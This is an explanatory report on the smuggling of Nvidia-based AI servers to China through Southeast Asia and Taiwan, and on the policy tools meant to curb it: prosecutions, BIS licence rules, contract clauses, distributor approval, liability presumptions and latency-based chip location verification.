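In total, 74 servers were delivered and 56 were stopped. Prosecutors put the illicit proceeds of one Flying Tiger boss at more than $21.2 million, or about $286,000 for each server delivered. The Next Web reports that a B300 server sells for around $1 million in China, nearly double the American price. On those figures, the boss would have kept more than half of the price difference.

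News reports differ on whether prosecutors charged eight people or nine. According to Taipei Times (2026), eight people are charged with breach of trust and forgery over the exports: Chang, two sales managers at Supermicro's Taiwan branch, Albatron's chief executive, Flying Tiger's president, a project manager at Chief Telecom, and the heads of a customs broker and a trading company. The ninth, the head of an electronics company, is charged in a related case over false invoices that allegedly drained about NT$39 million from Albatron. Albatron's chief executive and one of the Supermicro managers also face charges in that case. Flying Tiger's other boss, to whom prosecutors attribute the $21.2 million, is at large and was not among the nine.

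None of the eight is charged with an export offence as such. Breach of trust is roughly the crime of harming someone whose affairs one has agreed to look after, so prosecutors are treating the employers more as victims than as suspects. This fits the prosecutors' complaint that the defendants raised companies' compliance costs. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that Supermicro attributed the arrest of its two former employees to its cooperation with the authorities, and that prosecutors want the five-year maximum sentence for Chang and three others. No court has ruled on the charges.

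Customs officers stopped the last 56 servers after noticing irregularities in a shipment to Japan. The companies that made and sold the servers had a much better clue, which was Flying Tiger's promise that all 130 would stay in Taiwan. If customs had held a copy of that promise, an export declaration for any one of the servers would have contradicted it.

### Was OBON's lack of space a warning?

In the Supermicro case, no Nvidia employee is accused of lying, and the argument is over what Nvidia should have concluded from facts it could have checked. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* relays a Bloomberg report in which officials say that OBON, the Bangkok company Bloomberg identified as Company-1, lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre space its servers would need. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of working AI data centres, so a project of that size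 would have been hard to miss.

Nvidia replied that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country "is an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". It said startups can borrow against Nvidia servers to secure capital and infrastructure, including data-centre space. On this view, a customer may sensibly buy the hardware before finding a building for it.

OBON had credentials that could make it seem a plausible customer. The Next Web's *The Thai end of the Supermicro chip-smuggling case has a name* (2026) describes it as a public partner in Thailand's national AI strategy, and Siam AI, which OBON helped establish, became the country's first official Nvidia cloud partner. However, Thairath, a Thai news outlet, reports that OBON has a single director and is registered as a wholesaler, importer and exporter of computers and parts. A trading company can build a data centre, but it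 normally resells what it buys.

A growth plan can resolve BIS's red flag about missing power and space if it comes with a signed power contract, a building with an opening date and deliveries timed to match. Without these, it is only the buyer's statement of intent. Nvidia's argument is therefore reasonable for a first order but gets weaker with each later one. Company-1 spent about $2.5 billion over two years, and by the second year the servers bought in the first year should have been running somewhere.

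Some points also favour Nvidia. BIS published that red flag only on 13 May 2025, when most of the $510 million in servers that prosecutors traced to China had probably already shipped. The defendants allegedly gave false leases to Supermicro, which sold the servers, and what Nvidia itself saw is not public. The officials are also judging the orders in hindsight, after an indictment.

Daniel Remler, a former head of AI policy at the State Department, made a broader version of the officials' argument. He said he never got a straight answer on how so many chips could be going to Southeast Asia without serving customers in China. But chips there could lawfully serve Chinese customers over the internet until November 2026. A regional surplus of chips is therefore weaker evidence of smuggling than a single customer with far more servers than its electricity supply can run.

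### What the checks can establish

A contract is mainly useful after something has gone wrong. It gives the seller grounds to stop supplying a customer or to sue it, and gives a prosecutor a signed promise to compare with the facts. The wording determines how easily anyone can detect a breach. If a clause bans only resale to China, the seller has to find out where the goods went, whereas under a ban on all resale, like the one Flying Tiger accepted, any new owner is proof of a breach. The stricter clause doesn't suit distributors, whose business is resale, so sellers can use it only with customers who claim to be the end user.

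A visit before delivery can show whether the site has a room with enough power. A visit after delivery can show what is in the room that day, unless someone has filled it with dummy servers. Both checks depend on the inspector. In the Taiwan case, a diligent inspector might have asked the landlord how much space Flying Tiger had leased, but the landlord's project manager is one of the accused. The electricity company would have been a better source because it had nothing to gain from the sale.

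The unit a threshold is measured in matters too. Gigabyte's sample was a single rack, but it held as many GPUs as nine eight-GPU servers. A seller that counts racks or servers could treat it as a trial order and skip the visit. Counting GPUs or total TPP would avoid that. It would also catch a buyer that splits a large order into small ones, if someone adds the orders together.

Tracing a serial number is the quickest of these checks once somebody has the number. Gigabyte identified the first buyer within two days of Bloomberg's report. But the rack had left Gigabyte about a year earlier, and its serial number was disclosed only because a borrower had to describe the collateral. The number also identifies only the first buyer, because later resellers have no duty to tell Gigabyte who bought the rack from them. Tracing is even harder if someone sells a server's GPUs separately, or removes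 their markings, as the Houston defendants allegedly did.

### Who has a reason to look

Server makers and Nvidia each have reasons to leave the checking of resellers to the other. TechRadar notes that Nvidia has long put the duty to follow US rules on the companies that resell servers containing its chips. Server makers told UDN privately that Nvidia makes the final decision on the whitelist and is best placed to trace hardware. They said that following racks after a sale is unrealistic and that no company would impose stricter limits on itself than the law requires. Liu compared the work to food safety, where a company can take every reasonable care but cannot promise that nothing will go wrong.

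The server maker holds the contract and the serial numbers, but it knows only about its own sales. A customer could buy 30 servers each from Gigabyte, Dell and Supermicro, and each order might look modest for the customer's data centre. Nvidia can compare the orders if all three companies report their customers to it. Malaysia's trade minister has asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its records of them, which would let officials make the same comparison.

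A seller who turns down a suspicious order is certain to lose the sale but avoids only a possible penalty. Southeast Asia accounts for roughly a fifth to a quarter of Gigabyte's revenue. Gigabyte's shares fell by more than 6% on the morning of the press conference but closed only 1.1% lower, according to NewsBricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China*. Individual employees can have stronger motives than their employers to allow illegal sales. Prosecutors say one of the Supermicro managers in Taiwan told the other that he knew about the illegal sale and agreed to share the proceeds.

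Gigabyte tightened its checks before the story broke, but after it had sold the rack in 2025. Early in 2026 it began using a system that traces a customer's shareholders through three or four layers, and it now asks for copies of customers' rental contracts. UDN's *出貨馬來西亞伺服器機櫃樣本出現上海* adds that the company sends engineers to assess sites. Gigabyte says it has turned away a great many customers, but outsiders cannot check this.

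Sellers acted much faster once the law put the burden on them. After the rule of 19 November 2026, Nvidia's sellers told cloud companies that they could not buy GPUs if any of the computing power went to Chinese clients, according to Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*. Nvidia's earlier limit was 50%, and the rule itself allows a small amount. A complete ban is simpler to check than a percentage, and it protects the seller if the customer's figures are wrong. It also shuts out cloud companies whose Chinese business is small and lawful.

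## What have transit countries done, and what changes when shipments to them need a licence?

The EAR may cover servers shipped to Malaysia, but only Malaysian officers can open a crate at Kuala Lumpur's airport, and BIS needs the local government's help to search a warehouse or arrest a freight agent there. How much help BIS gets depends on local law, and breaking a US export rule is not by itself a crime in the countries that most of the alleged schemes passed through.

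### What each country punishes

Someone who moves smuggled AI servers through these five places risks quite different charges in each:

| Country | Law the smuggler may break | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | A permit requirement of July 2025, under the Strategic Trade Act 2010; customs law on false declarations | A sale between two companies inside Malaysia |
| Singapore | Fraud, if the buyer lied to the supplier; false declarations | A re-export that breaks only US rules |
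| Taiwan | The Foreign Trade Act, for listed goods sent to China without a permit; forgery; breach of trust | Prison for a missing permit when the goods went to most other countries, which is an administrative matter |
| Thailand | A 2019 act on goods that can help to make weapons of mass destruction | A server bought for ordinary commercial AI work |
| Indonesia | Customs law on false declarations | A truthfully declared re-export |

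Thailand and Indonesia have the laws least suited to controlling this trade. If Bloomberg has identified Company-1 correctly, the largest alleged scheme ran through Bangkok. Thai prosecutors might struggle to find an offence there unless someone had lied to customs or to a Thai company. Indonesia has long lacked a general law on strategic goods like Malaysia's, and 50 of the servers in the Taiwanese case allegedly passed through the country.

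### Malaysia's permit and the mislabelled servers

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin, or moving them through the country, would need a permit. Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) attributes the measure to US pressure to stop chips being rerouted to China. The ministry used a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010, under which a company must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping an unlisted item that it knows or suspects someone will misuse. The ministry presented the permit rule as a stopgap while it considered adding the chips to its regular list of strategic goods.

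Few of these chips are of "US origin" under the EAR, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Malaysian customs seems to read the phrase more broadly, to include American-designed chips, but a defendant could still dispute that reading in court.

On 15 October 2026, customs officers at the country's main airport applied the rule to 30 servers with advanced AI chips that they found in the free trade zone. The servers had come from one Asian country and were about to leave for another. The shipper had declared them as electric components and had no permit. Customs valued them at about 50 million ringgit ($12.2 million), or roughly $407,000 each. That is well above the $281,000 per server in the alleged Earthmade order, so these were probably newer than H100 machines.

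The airport's customs director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, linked the shipment to a syndicate she blamed for five smuggling attempts, including one in June in which officers seized 72 servers. She did not name the country of origin or the destination, but said a Malaysian firm that helped with the shipment was assisting the investigation. The 102 servers from the two seizures held about 800 GPUs, assuming eight in each. That is well under 1% of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers took into China in 2025, even if these were newer GPUs that each count as several H100s.

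Malaysia's permit rule lets officers stop a shipment for lacking a permit as well as for carrying a false label. Without the rule, the servers would have passed through under an honest label, because Malaysia would not have restricted the cargo itself. A smuggler now needs either a permit or a false label, and the false label is also an offence. Enforcing the rule still depends on inspecting the right shipments.

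The permit rule also applies only when chips cross the border, and the government does not seem to know who inside Malaysia owns them. On 30 November 2026, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani urged Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks, according to The Rakyat Post. The outlet also wrote that the government admits it has no specific law against physically re-exporting chips, but it quoted no minister saying so, and the permit requirement looks like such a law. Domestic sales are a more plausible gap, because a Malaysian wholesaler can sell a server to a Chinese company's office in Penang without anything leaving the country.

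The same day, deputy minister Sim Tze Tzin told the upper house of parliament that the government had directed data-centre operators using chips of five nanometres and below to follow BIS's new rules. Malaysia is telling companies to obey a foreign agency's regulation, a much bigger step than controlling its own exports. But the five-nanometre limit fits that regulation poorly, because Nvidia's A100 is a seven-nanometre chip that falls under 3A090, while many five-nanometre phone processors do not.

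### Why Singapore charged fraud

In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud by false representation, an offence that carries up to 20 years in prison. They allege that the men lied to server suppliers about who would end up with the machines.

Prosecutors charged fraud because tricking a supplier into selling a server is an offence in Singapore, while shipping it to China without an American licence is not. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated that policy on 17 November 2026, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, but said the government would act firmly against businesses that use Singapore to get around such controls or break Singapore's own laws.

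A fraud charge in Singapore treats the manufacturer as the victim, so the case depends on the manufacturer having asked a question and received a false answer. If a supplier sells to a trader without an end-user statement, there may be no lie to prosecute. If the supplier's own manager knows the truth, a defence lawyer can argue that the trader deceived nobody. The fraud law therefore works best against customers of companies that ask for end-user statements and don't know they are false.

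Prosecutors have since charged buyers further down the chain, alleging that those who bought the 917 servers Aperia International resold had reason to believe the goods were linked to Aperia's crimes. If the charge succeeds, a second buyer who never spoke to the manufacturer could also be liable. The case was still in progress in 2026, so its value as a precedent is unknown.

Singapore began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025, before US investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records. Police and customs investigated Megaspeed and Alice Huang over possible false declarations in server purchases, and Huang is no longer allowed to enter Singapore. BIS did not list Megaspeed until 21 months after the Singapore investigation began.

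### Why Taiwan charged breach of trust and forgery

Under Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act, sending listed strategic goods to mainland China without a permit can lead to five years in prison. In June 2025 Taiwan also put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted companies, so Taiwanese firms now need a permit to supply them.

The prosecutors in Keelung, who charged eight people over the 130 Supermicro servers, nevertheless relied on breach of trust and forgery. One likely reason is that most of the servers that left Taiwan allegedly went first to Indonesia or Japan, and a missing permit for those destinations would normally lead to a fine rather than prison. Another is that the insiders allegedly arranged the sale and the site inspection, while others handled the shipping. Prosecutors can prove that a manager falsified an inspection for his employer without proving that he planned each shipment.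 They probably lose little by this choice, because breach of trust also carries up to five years in prison.

The charge has the same weakness as in Singapore. If a company's owners had approved the false inspection, no employee would have betrayed them, and prosecutors would have had to rely on forgery or the export offence.

### What has needed a US licence since 19 November 2026

The US government responded to these routes by having the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) review the first sale. The interim rule that BIS published on 19 November requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. WilmerHale notes that the requirement depends only on the destination, not the use. A single server for reading X-rays in a Malaysian hospital therefore needs a licence, just as a cloud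 company's servers do.

The licence requirement depends on where the hardware goes, not where the seller sends the invoice, so servers billed to Singapore and delivered to Texas are unaffected. This matters most for Singapore. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, Nvidia booked $104 billion through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72% more than the year before. Wong said that the vast majority of advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. According to HeadTopics, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but only 1% of chips were in use there.

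BIS reviews applications case by case. According to the National Law Review, it considers the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how effective the destination country's export controls are, and how well that country works with BIS on enforcement. An applicant can't control the last two. A Thai bank with perfect paperwork may have a harder time getting a licence than a Malaysian one because Thailand's export control law is weaker.

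The exclusion for US-headquartered recipients depends on the exporter's monthly reports, which must also state the final destination and any additional end users. It does not apply to the separate control on data centres that serve Chinese companies, which WilmerHale notes has no exception for operators based in the United States. An American cloud company can fill a site in Johor with H200s under the exclusion, but it still needs a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP of that capacity to Chinese customers.

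Rented capacity makes the exclusion harder to apply. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) describes an agreement for Meta to rent Nvidia hardware at sites across the region from Firmus Grid, a cloud company backed by Nvidia. If Meta counts as the end user, the servers might not need a licence, whoever owns them. BIS has treated a Chinese company that rents more than half of a data centre's capacity as the party the hardware was exported for, and the same reasoning would help Meta. Nobody seems to have tested that argument.

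Goods already on their way when the rule appeared could continue under the old terms if they arrived within 30 days, according to A&O Shearman. That period ends on 19 December 2026. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

### How the Emirates escaped the list of five

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is another trading hub, and BIS put companies there on the Entity List in both September and October 2025. It also needs a licence for advanced chips, but on easier terms. Here is how the rules treat a server with B300 GPUs, which are too powerful for the channel that BIS opened to China in January 2026:

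| Destination | Licence for a locally owned buyer | BIS's starting position | Who is excused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Not needed | | |
| The five countries | Needed | Case by case | Companies with a US headquarters or parent, if the exporter reports |
| UAE | Needed | Approval | Government agencies and named companies |
| Other countries in groups D:1 and D:4 | Needed | Approval | |
| China, Macau and other D:5 countries | Needed | Denial | |

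Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026) explains that a July 2026 BIS rule moved the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4, where it was listed as a diversion risk, to A:5, a group for trusted partners. Chip shipments to A:5 countries don't need a licence, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE by naming it separately, then waived it for a list of approved recipients. The list covers government agencies (but not state-owned companies), certain US-headquartered AI companies and their subsidiaries, and two UAE companies whose approval runs out on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it.

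This is stricter than the treatment of Malaysia in one respect, because American companies must be on the list to qualify in the UAE but not in Malaysia. Locally owned buyers, however, are far better off in the UAE.

When BIS upgraded the UAE's export control status, it cited the country's position as a major US defence partner and its commitment to export controls, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Upgrades The UAE To Favorable Export Control Status* (2026). In the Emirates, Ata's *Major US boost for UAE* (2026) celebrated the first Arab state to join the group. The UAE gives the five countries a model to copy, although Singapore can reasonably say it has cooperated on enforcement too. On 17 November, its digital minister, Josephine Teo, and Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, agreed to work out arrangements for "trusted access" for users in Singapore.

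The US government has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion. The Commerce Department says it will watch for them and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export-control system. It may also put individual companies on the Entity List or temporarily bar them from receiving exports. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Import restrictions would hurt Malaysia and Thailand much more than a shortage of servers would, because both sell a lot of electronics to the United States.

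### Would a licence have stopped the earlier schemes?

A licence application tells officials the buyer's name, the quantity and the address before anything leaves. It also lets one agency see orders placed with different manufacturers. If Company-1 had needed licences in 2024, BIS could have added up its $2.5 billion in purchases and asked Thai officials whether any building had enough power for the hardware. The false leases might have worked on the first application, but they would have become harder to believe with each new one.

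The rule also means that prosecutors no longer have to prove the seller knew about the buyer's plans to establish a violation, because any unlicensed shipment to a Thai company is now one.

The licence would have done much less in the Earthmade case, because the reseller was already in the United States and allegedly exported the servers itself. A reseller willing to send servers to China illegally can also send them to Malaysia without a licence, or under a false label like the one on the servers in Kuala Lumpur. The new requirement at least gives US customs officers a reason to stop a correctly labelled server bound for Malaysia. Before, they needed evidence about its later route.

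The exclusion for American companies could be a new weak point. Earthmade, ALX Solutions, Hao Global and the property company in the Tampa case were all based in the United States. A similar front could claim that its own Malaysian subsidiary was the end user, and its exporter would then have to send BIS a report instead of applying for a licence. BIS would receive the report only after the servers had left, too late to stop the shipment, though a false report would be useful evidence for a prosecutor.

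### The first weeks

Exporters reacted before BIS made a decision. On 26 November 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that partners such as Dell and Supermicro told buyers about the halt, and that it was unclear whether it was temporary. Indian Defense News cites an unnamed person who says Nvidia has a way to release the delayed orders, but it gives no date. The reports did not mention Brazil.

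It is unclear from the reports whether the halt also stops deliveries to American-owned customers, who need no licence. If it does, it goes further than the rule. But while nobody is sure how to apply, refusing every order is the safest course for a seller, especially one whose chief executive is answering questions from Congress about smuggling.

Cloud companies complained mostly about procedure. According to Engadget, one executive told the *Financial Times* that "no one knows how to apply for this license". BIS's regulations allow up to 90 days to resolve an ordinary application, so a data centre already above the threshold for Chinese customers could not count on an answer by the 17 February 2027 deadline, even if it applied on the day the rule took effect.

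Lenders have also been cautious. The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia blocks chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia* relays a report that banks stopped issuing about $500 million in credit to Aolani, a Singapore company that had planned to lease computing capacity to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. This reflects the data-centre control more than the five-country licence, since the customer was Chinese. But a bank can't easily separate the two, because it wants to know both whether the servers will arrive and whether anyone may rent them.

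Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expects new projects to be delayed by months. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, he says those affected include traders and integrators who buy servers in Singapore and ship them on, as well as telephone companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips. Companies that rent from an American cloud provider will be less affected, so the rule favours US cloud companies over their local competitors, whether or not that was intended.

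Wong seemed fairly relaxed about the lost transshipment, which he thought Singapore could manage. He worried more about chips for local companies and data centres, and offered to let US officials check them, since Singapore's government tracks how they are deployed. Malaysia has more at stake, having attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to HeadTopics. Johari said he was unclear how the rules would affect individual firms' financing. China objected most strongly. Its foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, and The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions* reports that its commerce ministry hinted at retaliation.

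### Why these five, and where the trade might go

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the five countries as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, but has published little to support the choice. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence and does not show how much licences would achieve compared with better enforcement of the old rules. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), discusses only remote computing and does not name the five countries.

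Public cases support most of the list. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand recur in the US indictments, and Indonesia appears in the Taiwanese one. Hendrichs notes that most reported cases of the past two years passed through Southeast Asia. It is unclear why Brazil is listed, since none of the prosecutions described so far involves it. BIS may have intelligence that it cannot publish, or may want to close a route before smugglers adopt it. Without an explanation, Brazilian companies cannot tell what they would have to do to get Brazil off the list.

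The old cases also suggest where smugglers could go next. Some of the GPU shipments that C4ADS traced went through India and Vietnam. India is not among the five, and locally owned buyers there have generally not needed a licence. The same is true of locally owned buyers in Taiwan and Japan, and the defendants in the Keelung case allegedly used both places.

A licence requirement does not necessarily close a route. Vietnam came under the earlier requirement in November 2023, with a presumption of approval, and still appears in C4ADS's data, which runs to 2025, although some of those shipments may have been earlier. Kazakhstan is also in group D:1, so BIS presumes approval for shipments there but reviews those to Singapore case by case. Based on those rules alone, a smuggler would have reason to put a new front company in Kazakhstan, but a $2.5 billion order would look far stranger in Almaty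 than in Singapore. The Southeast Asian route worked partly because it ran alongside a large lawful trade in servers, which cannot move to another country as quickly as a shell company can.

The new rules may increase demand for smuggled servers as well as change the routes they take. Indian Defense News cites research that attributes about 24% of China's AI computing capacity to remote data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. If the rules cut off much of that capacity, Chinese companies that had been renting it lawfully will look for a replacement, and smuggled servers are one option. That would raise grey-market prices and the profit from evading the licence requirement. BIS could relieve some of this pressure by approving licences case by case for modest Chinese workloads, but by early December it had not indicated how readily it would do so.

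## Which other rules and tools could reduce diversion?

A licence requirement for shipments to Malaysia lets officials check the declared buyer before the servers leave. It does much less to prevent a buyer from lying convincingly, a trader from shipping without applying, or servers from being sent elsewhere two years later. Lawmakers, regulators and Nvidia have tried or proposed other measures for those cases, including contract clauses and software that estimates a chip's location.

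### Contracts that forbid resale

Since 2024, the European Union (EU) has required companies that sell certain sensitive goods outside the EU to prohibit re-export to Russia in their sales contracts. The goods include processors and memory chips of the kinds found in Russian weapons. The contract must give the seller an adequate remedy for a breach, and the seller must report any breach it learns of to its national authority. Sales to partner countries such as the United States and Japan are exempt.

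The EU also requires companies that deal in the goods Russia's arms industry wants most to assess the risk of their products reaching Russia, document the assessment and adopt controls to match. The same companies must make sure that businesses they own outside the EU do this too, which matters because a European manufacturer may sell through its own subsidiary in Singapore or Hong Kong.

These rules concern Russia, but the United States could adopt similar ones to keep AI chips from being diverted to China. BIS currently recommends that sellers of AI servers collect an end-use certificate, but it does not generally require them to put a resale ban in the contract.

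A compulsory clause would have changed little in the cases that involved false promises. Gigabyte's Malaysian customer had already agreed not to resell to restricted destinations, and Flying Tiger had accepted a ban on all resale. Company-1 allegedly forged leases and staged dummy servers, so it would probably have signed a compulsory clause too. The EU's reporting duty might have helped more. Gigabyte at first refused to tell reporters who had bought the rack that turned up in Shanghai, but under the EU rule a seller must notify the authorities once it knows of a breach.

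The clause would work better for hardware that passes through several resellers, but only if the law required each buyer to impose it on the next. The EU rule binds the EU seller, so a distributor in Hong Kong may have promised not to ship to Russia without promising to ask the same of its customers. In Singapore, a chain of such promises would have given prosecutors a document signed by the companies that bought Aperia's 917 servers.

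Outsiders can't easily measure compliance with the EU rule because the clauses are in private contracts. The trade evidence is discouraging but ambiguous. ICIJ's 2026 investigation described Hong Kong firms supplying European technology to Russia's war effort about two years after the clause became compulsory. Those goods may have come from a seller that left the clause out, a customer that ignored it, a reseller that never signed one, or stock bought before the requirement began.

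The clause is easy to draft but may be hard to get signed. Chinese law lets the government act against companies that help to carry out foreign sanctions, so a Chinese buyer of ordinary electronics may refuse the clause and buy elsewhere. This matters little for an H200 server, which the seller could not lawfully send to China without a licence anyway.

### Approving the distributor

A regulator could vet hardware distributors instead of relying on their signed assurances. BIS already vets chip designers, whose descriptions of their chips a foundry may then accept as honest, and packaging companies, which may then confirm a chip's transistor count. A list of approved distributors could work similarly. To stay on it, a distributor would have to record every resale and open its warehouse and books to inspectors.

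The effect of approving distributors would depend mainly on whom they could sell to. If they could sell to anyone, approval would cover only one sale down the chain. If they could sell only to declared end users or other approved distributors, they could still hold stock for customers they had not yet found. Under this stricter rule, both buyers of Aperia's 917 servers would have needed either approval or a site where they could run the machines.

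Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a Bloomberg report from autumn 2026 that Southeast Asian companies must enrol in Nvidia's tracking service, Fleet Intelligence, to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners get a public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, which Nvidia could withhold from companies that don't enrol. Nvidia had not clarified whether existing partners must also enrol to keep their status.

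Approval has a poor record in the cases so far. Flying Tiger was on Nvidia's whitelist and ordered through an authorised Supermicro distributor. OBON's link to Siam AI, an official Nvidia cloud partner that denies any part in smuggling, made OBON a more believable customer. Approval makes a company's paperwork look more credible, which gives smugglers a reason to acquire an approved company or recruit someone inside it.

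Approval also favours distributors that are already large. A new integrator in Jakarta would need a trading record to get approved, but would need approval to build that record. However, losing approval could ruin a distributor that depends on Nvidia hardware, and the regulator could impose that penalty without extraditing anyone. As of December 2026, the closest equivalent to such a scheme is the separate private whitelists that Nvidia and the server makers run.

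### Making the exporter answer for resale

A stricter liability rule would leave the method to the seller and penalise it if the hardware ended up in the wrong place. It could take either of two forms:

- **A duty to trace.** The exporter would have to know who holds each server for a set period, say three years, however many times it changes hands. Losing track would be an offence even if the server never left Malaysia.
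- **A presumption.** If a server turned up in China without a licence, the law would treat the exporter as having known, unless it could show that it had made specified checks.

BIS already uses presumptions against foundries and, since November 2026, against suppliers to data centres that will not disclose their customers. A general rule would extend these presumptions to ordinary resale. It would work only for civil penalties, because in a US criminal trial prosecutors must prove what the defendant knew.

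The argument for a stricter rule is that the exporter can usually check a buyer at lower cost than anyone else. Suppose a buyer orders 20 servers at $281,000 each, the price in the alleged Earthmade order, and there is a 20% chance that it will divert them. If the authorities detect a quarter of diversions, the seller has a 5% chance of a penalty under the stricter rule. The civil maximum is twice the value of the goods, or about $11.2 million, so the expected penalty is about $560,000. A site visit and a call to the electricity company might cost $20,000. If they halved the risk of diversion, they would cut the expected penalty by about $280,000, so the seller would make these checks without BIS having to specify them. Under the present rules, the seller can feel reasonably safe if the customer's papers look right.

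The same arithmetic shows why sellers might overreact. If the profit on each server is 10%, the seller earns about $560,000 on the order, which equals the expected penalty. It would therefore do better to refuse any customer it thinks is more than 20% likely to be a smuggler, including many that are honest. With smaller margins or better detection, it would refuse more customers. Whether that is too cautious depends on how much harm a diverted server does, which supporters and opponents of these controls also disagree about.

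Sellers' behaviour in late 2026 suggests this is a practical worry. Nvidia's sellers reportedly went further than the November rule by cutting off every cloud company with Chinese clients, and Nvidia halted shipments to four countries where licences were still available in principle. Both decisions came during a scandal that made Nvidia unusually nervous, so a stricter rule in calmer times might have less effect. Under such rules, sellers tend to drop small, new customers in countries with a bad reputation.

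A presumption may also be unfair, because a company would have to prove what it did not know, perhaps years later, about a buyer that has closed its office and has no reason to help. BIS could address much of this objection with a safe harbour that protects exporters that made the listed checks, even if a forger got past all of them. But a safe harbour tends to become a checklist, and the alleged Supermicro scheme consisted largely of giving auditors the items on a checklist.

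A duty to trace also raises a commercial problem. A distributor's customer list is its main asset, and it will not want to give the list to a manufacturer that could sell to those customers directly. Sending the names to a government agency instead would avoid this. Taiwanese server makers have said that tracking racks after a sale is unrealistic. That is true if they have to do it by telephone, but less clearly true for machines that are usually connected to the internet.

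According to press accounts, none of the three chip bills now attached to the US defence package would create a general liability rule of this kind. One would, however, let the Commerce Department demand much of the information a tracing duty would produce.

### How timing can locate a chip

A computer at a known address, called a landmark, can check roughly where a chip is by measuring how long the chip takes to reply:

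1. The landmark sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker built into it, and sends the result back.
3. The landmark checks that the signature belongs to that chip and notes how much time has passed.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of delay allows at most about 100 kilometres of distance.

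Suppose a company declares that an accelerator is in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, and a landmark in Singapore gets a signed reply from it after 6 milliseconds. At the speed of a signal in fibre, the chip must be within 600 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, 6 milliseconds would allow only 900 kilometres. If the chip were slow and took another 10 milliseconds to sign, the total of 16 would allow 1,600 kilometres by fibre or about 2,400 in a vacuum, which would still rule out Shenzhen.

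A quick reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one could mean either that the chip is far away or that the network is busy. An owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive faster than physics allows. A smuggler could put another computer in Johor to answer for a chip in Shenzhen, but without the key, that computer would have to forward the random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which takes the same 26 milliseconds. The smuggler could cheat only by extracting the key from the chip, so the method depends on how well the key is protected.

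Location is harder to verify close to China. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would have to receive the chip's reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule China out, which leaves almost no time for delays in the network equipment or the chip itself. More landmarks help, since the chip has to lie inside every landmark's circle, but a landmark on the far side of the country has a larger circle. Malaysia, Singapore and southern Thailand, where many of the alleged schemes ran, are far enough from China to avoid this problem.

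Timing also doesn't show who is using a chip. A GPU in Johor that a Chinese company rents over the internet would pass every check.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring something like this for exported AI chips, although its requirement has become looser with time. The Senate text introduced in May 2025, as published by the U.S. Congress, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require covered products to carry mechanisms that "implement location verification". The version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered as an amendment to the House defence bill in June 2026 lets Commerce accept any of several mechanisms. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, lists these:

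- periodic audits or inventories at the end user's approved site
- periodic statements that every chip is accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another party that Commerce considers reliable
- replies to a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- other methods that show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the product

The amendment covers products classified under 3A090 and 4A090, and related machines, if they are designed or marketed for data centres. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so a chip made in Taiwan that never enters the United States would be covered. Commerce could vary the mechanism by region and by company. It could also keep a record of the location and current end user of every covered product abroad, and require anyone who designs, sells, distributes or physically guards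 the hardware to supply that information.

That record may matter more than the mechanism. Nobody outside the companies can currently list the servers that are supposed to be in Malaysia, so a missing server goes unnoticed until someone finds it elsewhere. With a register, BIS could have seen Company-1's orders over two years together and asked about the roughly 50,000 GPUs that Megaspeed imported but Nvidia had not catalogued.

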